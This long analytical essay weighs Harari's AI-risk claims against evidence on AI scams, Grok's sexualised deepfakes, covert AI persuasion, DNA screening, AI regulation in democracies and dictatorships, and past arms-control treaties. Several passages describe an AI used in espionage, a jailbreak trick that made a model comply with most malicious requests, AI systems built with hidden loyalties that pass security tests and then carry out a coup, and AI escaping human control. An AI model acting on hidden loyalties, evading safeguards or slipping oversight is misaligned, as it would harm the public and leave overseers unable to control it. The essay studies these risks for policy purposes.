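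Scammers in a lawless area also need a way to reach their victims. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that were shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI to impersonate public figures. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can contest it. It does not trace the advertisements to Southeast Asia, but it suggests that a platform in a rich country could stop some fraud no matter where the fraud starts.

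AI has made state propaganda easier to write, but much of it still reaches few people. In June 2025 OpenAI described ten operations that had misused its models, four of them probably from China, and found little sign that most of the propaganda had reached a real audience.

The strongest example of AI doing something new comes from espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got into a few of the organisations. Claude sometimes invented findings, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic is American and the suspected sponsor is a great power, so weak rules in a small state played no role.

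These accounts come mostly from companies describing misuse of their own products, and the companies cannot see what people do with open-weight models on private computers. The accounts are also at least a year old, and the models that have since broken into a hardened test network would give the same criminals considerably more help.

### A careless company in a rich democracy

The largest number of fake images came from an American company, Elon Musk's xAI. On Musk's social network, X, people can ask the company's AI chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images there between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women, after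 using AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checking a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images of people, including more than 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. The nonprofit also counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves, so the three million is not a count of victims. Even so, the scale was new, since one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

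Governments reacted within days but separately. According to Geopolitical Monitor, Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain and France investigated, and California sent a legal demand to stop. The company responded by complying "in jurisdictions where it is illegal". It first limited image-making on X to paying users, then barred Grok's X account from showing real people in revealing clothing. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still produced sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

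The EU already had a law for this, the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, read X's three reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Eleven months after the scandal, the European Commission was still investigating.

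Vergnolle adds that the US government was pressing Europe to enforce the law less. According to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, the US also announced that it would join Musk's attempt to overturn a fine on X. The fine was for other breaches, not Grok, but the dispute illustrates how a great power can defend its companies in a way that small states cannot. The EU takes little diplomatic risk when it threatens an offshore website.

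The images spread across borders and harmed many people. But they did not leave anyone unable to tell what was real, as Harari fears fake humans will. Many users of X knew the pictures were fake because they had watched others ask for them.

### Fake humans and real opinions

Harari worries that programs posing as people could win our trust and change our minds without our noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something close to this with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

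This result is reassuring about hidden persuasion, at least for one policy and one way of slipping arguments in. A one-point shift could still decide a close vote. But to shift a whole electorate that much, someone would need to control an assistant that most voters used for weeks, and the companies best placed to do that are in the United States and China. A propagandist in a small country would not have that access. The chatbot also did not pretend to be a friend or a fellow voter, as Harari's fake humans would, so the experiment did not test that form of deception.

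*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was better at open persuasion than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which is a harder test than asking people for their opinions. A foreign government's main obstacle is therefore getting people to talk to its AI at all. The propagandists OpenAI caught in 2025 failed to do this, so better arguments would not have helped them. This obstacle protects people less against fraud, because a scammer needs to hold the attention of only a few people.

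Opposing campaigns can also use the same tools, which may cancel some of the effect on opinion but would do less to protect trust. People who know that any speaker might be a machine may come to doubt honest speakers too, and neither experiment measured that.

### Screening orders for DNA

There is no comparable record of harm for the pandemic that Harari imagines, so the best evidence concerns precautions. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories all over the world, and many check who the customer is and whether the order matches something dangerous. These checks would stop some people regardless of what AI had taught them, which is why many proposals on AI and biology include them.

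At the end of 2025, neither the United States nor Britain nor the EU had a law in force that obliged every seller to make these checks:

- The United States published a framework in 2024 that made screening a condition of federal research money: funded laboratories were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Buyers without federal money fell outside it.
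- Britain published guidance in October 2024, which companies could follow voluntarily.
- The European Commission proposed mandatory checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

Much of the screening of gene synthesis orders is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to screen their orders and customers. The group has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world market.

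Sellers with an 80% share of the market may stop far fewer than 80% of dangerous orders by screening, because malicious customers, unlike innocent ones, have a reason to look for a seller that does not screen. If such a seller is easy to find, screening by the rest may provide almost no protection, as with a weakest-link good. It still helps if it forces a malicious buyer to search for longer and make more enquiries, any of which might attract attention. It would help more if companies told one another about orders they had refused, because the next seller would then know about the refusal.

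If a lax state has even one seller, it could matter more here than in any of the other cases, because that seller might serve customers everywhere. The industry is concentrated in rich countries and China, so a few governments could close most of the gap by imposing binding rules on companies in their own territory. At the end of 2025, the three discussed here had not done so. Governments could also bar their laboratories from buying from foreign sellers that don't screen, which would give those sellers a commercial reason to start.

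### Does the absence of a catastrophe reassure?

The recorded harms are far too small to endanger humanity. Scam profits of $40 billion are about 0.04% of the world's yearly output, and AI can account for only part of them. Bostrom's economic threshold for civilisational devastation is more than a thousand times higher.

Whether three years without a catastrophe should reassure someone depends on how large a risk they feared. Suppose that at the start of 2024 someone thought the yearly risk of an AI-related catastrophe was equally likely to be 20% or 1%. The chance of getting through three years safely is about 51% in the first case and 97% in the second, so after three safe years they should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 35%. If the choice had been between 1% and 0.1%, the same three years would have barely changed their estimate, because both risks make three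 safe years very likely, yet a 1% yearly risk would be intolerable over a few decades.

Years without a catastrophe are also evidence of lower risk only if AI could have caused one in those years. The models of 2024 could help an attacker much less than those of late 2026. If only the last six months count as evidence, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 47%.

We can learn more from smaller incidents than from the absence of large ones. Fraud happens every day, so banks and police can see how much worse AI makes it and whether their defences keep up. Their record is fairly strong evidence that the damage in this part of Harari's argument is serious but limited. There would be no similar series of minor cases to learn from before a dictator let an AI launch nuclear weapons, and there might be none before an engineered pandemic.

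## Democracies and dictatorships compared

If dictators are unusually likely to let an AI make a nuclear decision, a country's form of government could matter more than its AI laws. Harari thinks it might, and in *Nexus* he calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

### One ruler to persuade

Harari explains why in an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". *Nexus* compares this to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, because Sejanus controlled what information reached him. An AI that summarised a modern ruler's intelligence reports would have similar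 influence.

Harari also worries about AI that makes mistakes, even if it has no ambitions. A regime that treats its leader as infallible may come to treat its AI the same way, and it has no independent courts or newspapers to point out mistakes.

He also finds hope in dictators' fear of losing power. Roman emperors and Soviet leaders had more to fear from their own subordinates than from democratic revolutions, so dictators should be reluctant to create something more powerful than themselves that they cannot control. But this fear may not make them regulate AI well. They would need experts with the authority to overrule the machine, and those experts could also limit the dictators' power. Dictators might prefer to keep AI away from their own decisions and use it on their subjects instead.

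In an earlier essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) warned that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. This is compatible with the claim that AI could also weaken dictators, since it could make a ruler stronger against the public but more vulnerable to whoever controls his information.

Democratic checks help least in Harari's own nuclear example. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress, a court or the cabinet. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but nobody else has a formal veto. An AI that misled the president during a crisis would therefore need to persuade only one person, as in a dictatorship. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only China, North Korea and Russia are plainly dictatorships.

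### Which uses the laws restrain

The laws of China, the United States and the European Union can be compared more directly. The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. It bans some uses, including social scoring and AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The law presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

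In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that its requirement to disclose AI-generated content took effect in August 2026.

In the United States, individual states have gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. They must also give California summaries of their risk assessments for models used only internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

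Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but now thinks transparency is not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for mandatory testing by outsiders and for giving the government power to block the release of dangerous models.

China still had no unified national AI law in November 2026, according to the Chinese news organisation Caixin, though officials promised to speed up work on one. Its regulators write separate rules for particular technologies and uses, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. Providers of public chatbots must follow the state's rules on content, and many must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment.

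China has been at least as quick as the democracies to regulate fake humans. Since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content, and Mills reports that regulators punished the makers of two popular apps for breaking labelling rules. China also regulates AI companions, under rules that Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services* dates to July 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, explains that these rules ban virtual partners for minors.

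China does less to restrain the development of powerful models. In January 2026, an amendment to its Cybersecurity Law added the law's first article on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new binding duties for developers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover a model that a company develops but never offers to the public. The draft rules on AI companions had a similar gap. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* pointed out that they excluded in-house use and products for users abroad. A company could therefore comply fully in China while its products harmed users in other countries.

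Chinese officials know about the larger dangers. Concordia AI's index of its briefings, *AI Safety in China*, lists one from September 2026 on the regulator's warnings about loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. The regulator also guides a national safety framework, whose third version came out that month. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described an earlier version as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at a Shanghai AI conference, found that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and politically sensitive content.

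The differences are smaller when the government itself is the user:

| Use of AI | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the most capable models | Binding duties to assess and reduce risks | Disclosure and reporting duties in some states | Mostly non-binding guidance on catastrophic risks |
| Passing off AI content as human | Disclosure duties | A patchwork of state laws | Mandatory labels |
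| Live facial recognition by police in public | Banned, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats | No general federal ban | Permitted for public security |
| Military use | Exempt from the AI Act | Mainly the military's own policies | Outside the civilian AI rules |

The EU's exemption covers any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates it. In the United States, a Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. Amodei also points to gaps in American surveillance law. The government can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and AI could infer far more from it than human analysts could.

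So none of these laws would stop a ruler from giving an AI a role in launching nuclear weapons. The EU's and California's rules do more than China's to address models that could help someone start a pandemic, but none of the three outright bans publishing such a model's weights.

### Do democracies keep their promises?

How well a country regulates AI at home may not predict whether it will keep an international promise. Political scientists have reasons to expect democracies to be more reliable than dictatorships, since voters or courts can punish a leader who breaks a treaty, and a free press makes it harder to break one secretly. But elections can also bring to power a government that never wanted the treaty.

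Much of the evidence concerns military alliances. One early count found that allies honoured their commitments in only 27% of wars. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) read what each treaty required and found that states had kept their promises about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944. In many apparent betrayals, the treaty had not obliged the ally to fight.

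*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that non-democracies were more likely than democracies to break their alliance commitments, and that major powers were more likely to do so than weaker states. For a powerful democracy, these two effects worked in opposite directions. In a later study, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that dictatorships became more likely to abandon an alliance early when a new leader relied on different supporters from the previous one, but democracies did not.

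Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. They found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war, and argued that changing majorities make it hard for a democracy to commit its future governments. The studies disagree partly because they define a broken promise differently. Staying out of a war violates a treaty only if the treaty required the ally to join.

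Evidence from outside military affairs suggests that the rule of law predicts whether countries keep international commitments better than elections do. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund could make not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Countries that made the commitment were less likely to impose restrictions. Countries with a strong rule of law were also more likely to comply, but after accounting for this, more democratic countries were not.

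*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used the same case to question whether the commitment had changed anything, arguing that countries signed when they already expected to comply. Suppose that 50 states sign a ban and 45 keep it. If 43 of those 45 would never have done the banned thing anyway, the ban changed the behaviour of only two states, even though the compliance rate is 90%. After correcting for unobserved reasons for signing, von Stein found that the commitment itself had little effect. In a reply the same year, Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed and still found an effect.

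The same problem would affect any comparison of regimes. If democracies mostly sign treaties that suit them, their good record is weak evidence that they would comply with one that required them to give up a military advantage. Agreements on AI would be a harder test than agreements on payments for trade, because each side would have more to gain by cheating and the cheating would be harder to detect.

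Dictatorships also differ from one another. *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (Mattes and Rodríguez, 2014) found that single-party regimes cooperated more than regimes built around one person. Party colleagues can hold a leader to account, make sudden policy changes harder and let foreigners see more of how the government makes decisions. This supports Harari's point about paranoid individuals, but not the broader claim about dictatorships. China has a ruling party with tens of millions of members, but it fits the single-party category less clearly than its constitution suggests if Xi Jinping has weakened the party's collective leadership.

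An agreement on AI would also need someone inside each country to enforce it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an online critique of a proposed AI treaty, objects that the treaty relies on independent national regulators that could shut down training runs, but regulatory independence is hardly even an aspiration in China's political system. To monitor China, other countries would have to rely more on inspections and their own intelligence. In a democracy, they could also learn something from lawsuits, journalists and whistleblowers. Secrecy is probably the strongest reason to distrust dictatorships on this subject, as the Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons programme suggests. Average compliance rates do not capture that secrecy well.

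### How AI has helped autocrats so far

Dictators might resist an AI that could manipulate them, but they have readily bought AI to monitor the public. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They used news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost three million government contracts to compare what local governments bought before and after unrest in their area. Purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras rose in the quarter after unrest.

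The study used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced protest. People are more likely to protest in good weather, and neither the police nor the protesters control it. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere, which suggests that the technology worked. But those places may also have had other policing advantages, and news records miss protests that censors hid.

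In the two years after winning a government contract, the companies also produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for ordinary customers. Repression therefore did not seem to hold back the AI industry, and the government's demand may have helped it grow. However, these results concern facial recognition before ChatGPT. A company that builds language models, which the state also censors, may gain less from the state than one that needs government video to train a camera system.

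*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the same economists, examines where such technology is sold. An early version of the study counted 201 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American AI exports did not show this pattern, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technologies. Purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but these countries may have bought the technology because they were already becoming more repressive.

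Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the stronger claim that Chinese exports have enabled autocrats abroad to stifle dissent more effectively. The economists' evidence fits this claim but does not establish it. American companies also sold many facial recognition systems abroad.

The studies suggest that AI has so far made dictators safer at home, and they show no sign that it controls them. This could prolong the danger Harari describes, because a ruler whom nobody can remove has more years in which to make a catastrophic mistake. But facial recognition cameras don't influence a ruler's judgement, so their success is poor evidence of how rulers would treat an AI adviser.

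### When rulers no longer need people

The democratic checks Harari relies on consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. That night, 190 members got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it credited citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

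Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to help or at least stand aside. If AI systems did their work, a very small group could carry out a coup, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which this might happen:

- A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader, not to the law.
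- People at an AI company build hidden loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the armed forces depended on them.
- A few people gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

As an invented example, suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 77%. The 0.6% figure overstates how well people guard against a coup, because soldiers watch one another and may all obey once a coup seems likely to succeed, and because a plot can survive a few refusals. Even so, fewer accomplices means fewer chances for someone to refuse or warn others.

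The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and on governments letting it do so before they have safeguards. Davidson and colleagues describe possible routes to a coup but do not measure how likely one is. A robot army would take a long time to build, and others might notice the work. But the third route needs no robots at first, and it would begin inside a company that had never shown outsiders its best model.

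One proposal is that companies check their models for hidden loyalties and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model could not control them all. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should have to respond to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. He would also ban their use inside the United States, because a trained soldier is more likely than a drone to refuse an illegal order.

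If democracies adopted such rules, AI might strengthen their checks on power, since a system that reliably refused unlawful orders would be harder to intimidate than a conscript. A dictator has no reason to build an AI that would obey a court instead of him. But even in a democracy, someone has to decide what the system treats as lawful, and that person could become the only one an AI or a plotter needs to win over.

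These arguments reverse part of Harari's comparison. Davidson and colleagues focus on the places where the most capable AI is being developed, and most leading developers are in a democracy. Before AI can replace officials and soldiers, democratic institutions give the United States an advantage over China. Once it can, that advantage may depend on rules the United States has not yet written.

### Should democracies lead?

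Anthropic argues in *2028* that democracies must lead in developing and using AI, because the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for it. China's Communist Party could use frontier AI to strengthen China's army and to automate repression, which has always depended on human enforcers. Anthropic wants the United States to further restrict China's access to chips and American models, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

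It also argues that a wide lead would make AI safer. When rivals are evenly matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Stafford and colleagues' model gives this some support, because in it the laggard most likely to cut corners is a hostile one that is only slightly behind.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. In an American government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an online essay, also says that all of China's frontier companies have worse safety practices than even xAI.

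Anthropic would benefit commercially if the United States held back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but not to reject it. The difference in safeguards may also have causes besides dictatorship, since Chinese companies publish more of their weights, have less compute and started later. According to Asia Society, several people at the Shanghai conference argued that American chip restrictions make safety worse by leaving Chinese companies with fewer resources for testing.

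A more basic objection is that the United States already leads, and the newest dangers have appeared there first, including AI that can break into hardened networks and Grok's sexualised images. An AI that escaped human control because it was more capable than any before it would most likely do so in the country with the most capable AI. A larger American lead would prevent China from creating that danger first, but it would not stop an American company from doing so.

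A lead reduces this risk only if the leader uses it to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", so the United States has not yet given up any of it for caution. Amodei came closer to proposing a slowdown in September 2026, when he called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

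The United States, a democracy, and China, a dictatorship, both rejected the idea in the same month. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", while President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Their reasons differed, but their shared refusal matters most for a race. An analyst quoted by The News International said that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American companies. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

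The argument that democracies should lead in AI is strongest when the concern is permanent repression. A company or president who abuses AI in a democracy may still lose a lawsuit or an election, and if those checks fail, other democracies remain. The argument is weaker when the concern is an accident, because a catastrophe would do just as much harm if a well-meaning company in a free country caused it.

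Amodei's longer plan tries to combine leadership with restraint through a coalition of democracies that shares chips, coordinates safety rules and rejects AI-powered repression. Other countries could join once they met its standards, and Amodei hopes all of them eventually would. But if the coalition also denies its rivals chips, it may find it harder to persuade them that its safety rules are not another way to hold them back.

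### Regime type, capability or state capacity?

Only two countries are at the frontier, one a democracy and the other a dictatorship, so statistics cannot separate the effect of regime type from the effects of their other differences. Any comparison has to be based on reasoning about how each kind of danger would come about.

Some dangers could come only from a frontier AI developer or a nuclear power, and most dictatorships are neither. Among the few states that are capable enough, the type of regime may make a difference. Fewer people can stop a personal dictator's mistaken decision, and a secretive state is less likely to warn its neighbours. The Soviet Union admitted the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident only after a power station in Sweden had detected the radiation.

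Companies in democracies also withhold information about dangers. X left Grok out of its risk reports, for example, but journalists and researchers could still count the images and publish the total. That openness makes it easier to learn from a small accident before a larger one happens, though it does not prevent the first one.

State capacity probably matters more than regime type for private misuse, as with the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. Al-Qaeda pursued biological weapons in Afghanistan, where the Taliban sheltered it. A dictatorship with an effective police force might well stop such a group sooner than a poor democracy would. Yet Aum Shinrikyo built its chemical and biological weapons programme in Japan, a rich democracy with a capable state. The police were slow to investigate a registered religious organisation, and the group killed people with nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994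 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The authorities did not stop its biological attacks, which failed for technical reasons.

A government deciding which states to watch would therefore do better to look first at what each state's leaders, companies and residents can do, and then at who could stop them. Who could stop them depends partly on elections, but also on whether regulators, officers and engineers can refuse an order and whether outsiders would find out. By that standard, a small dictatorship with no advanced AI is a far smaller concern than either superpower, and the United States would need watching even if all its institutions worked as Harari hopes.

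## Earlier treaties and the states that stayed out or cheated

Governments had to deal with states that didn't cooperate long before AI. Most countries agreed to do without nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and to help wipe out smallpox and polio. Each time, a few countries stayed out, cheated or could not do their part. None of them has caused a worldwide catastrophe so far, but only some of the reasons for this apply to AI.

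### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. Nine countries have them now. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the original four, and South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

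The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, but commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology. About 190 states joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

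The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist overstates what the treaty achieved. Many countries that could have built a bomb might have chosen not to anyway, because of the cost or because their neighbours would then have wanted one. States often sign agreements to do what they already intend to do, a problem von Stein raised about payments agreements.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb, only once. Samples taken by inspectors suggested it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, and changed its mind a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until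 2002, when the deal collapsed in a dispute over uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, and it left the treaty.

The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a survey of how such agreements end, notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's departure as legitimate. The lack of recognition made little practical difference. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006 and five more by 2017, despite increasingly severe UN sanctions. China remained its main trading partner, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

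The inspectors caught North Korea but could not stop it, and in Iraq they did not detect the cheating at all. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. Many states have accepted it.

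Nuclear inspections work as well as they do because the essential material is so hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb makers usually want uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that a state might be able to build a bomb with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or with 8 kilograms of plutonium. Producing either takes a reactor or an enrichment plant and much specialised equipment, which satellite images, customs checks and dust samples can reveal.

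Even so, a holdout helped others get that equipment. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, a well-regulated democracy where he had worked for a contractor. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American and British intelligence officers penetrated his network, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later.

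Pressure has worked best on governments that depended on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan began nuclear weapons programmes but gave them up when the United States, which protected them, objected. Japan and West Germany had less reason to start because they had American security guarantees. India and Pakistan were harder to punish. The United States imposed sanctions after both tested bombs in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual rule against supplying states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

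Nine states have nuclear weapons, four of them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whether that counts as a success depends on how much harm one more nuclear state can do. The world has survived those four, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But if a single AI project outside an agreement could destroy everyone, an AI treaty with four holdouts like these would have failed.

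### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia still does. A handful of officials support the convention, compared with roughly 2,500 people at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

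Around ten states, including Israel, remain outside the Biological Weapons Convention, but its greatest failure involved a member. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty documents, responded to the ban by expanding its weapons programme, much of it hidden behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

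In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, took a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line.

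Western governments learned the size of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, the same year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's laboratories, but Russia never opened its main military sites and the visits soon stopped. The American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

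Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too. In fact, President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Without inspectors, the United States had no convincing way to show that it had stopped, and the Soviet Union would have had the same problem if it had complied.

Inspections might not have prevented the cheating. Vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as biological weapons factories, and a crew can clean a fermenter before visitors arrive. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. Inspectors might well have missed a small programme, but one with tens of thousands of employees would have been much harder to explain away, and the risk of exposure might have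 kept such a programme smaller.

AI research resembles biology in that the same work can serve a harmless product or a dangerous one, a small team can do some of it in an ordinary building, and companies have secrets they do not want inspectors to see. The Soviet case is also a reason not to rely on counting signatures, since a list of members would have shown the Soviet Union as a founder in good standing and Israel as the problem.

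### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a timetable for phasing them out. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with non-members, or import refrigerators and similar goods containing CFCs from them. These rules made it expensive to stay out, and more so with each new member. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves $10 million a year by ignoring the protocol and earns $40 million a year by exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs. Once the countries that buy a quarter of those exports have joined, it loses as much as it saves, and if more join, it is better off joining too. South Korea,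 which had a growing electronics industry, stayed out at first but joined in 1992.

Poorer countries also got an extra ten years to comply and money from a fund that richer members paid into. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members kept it in the treaty, and donors paid to close its CFC factories. Russian CFC production ended in 2000.

The Montreal Protocol ended almost all permitted production of CFCs worldwide in 2010. In 2018 researchers led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), found that somebody was still making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to blow insulating foam. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, CFC-11 emissions in 2014 to 2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above the average for 2002 to 2012.

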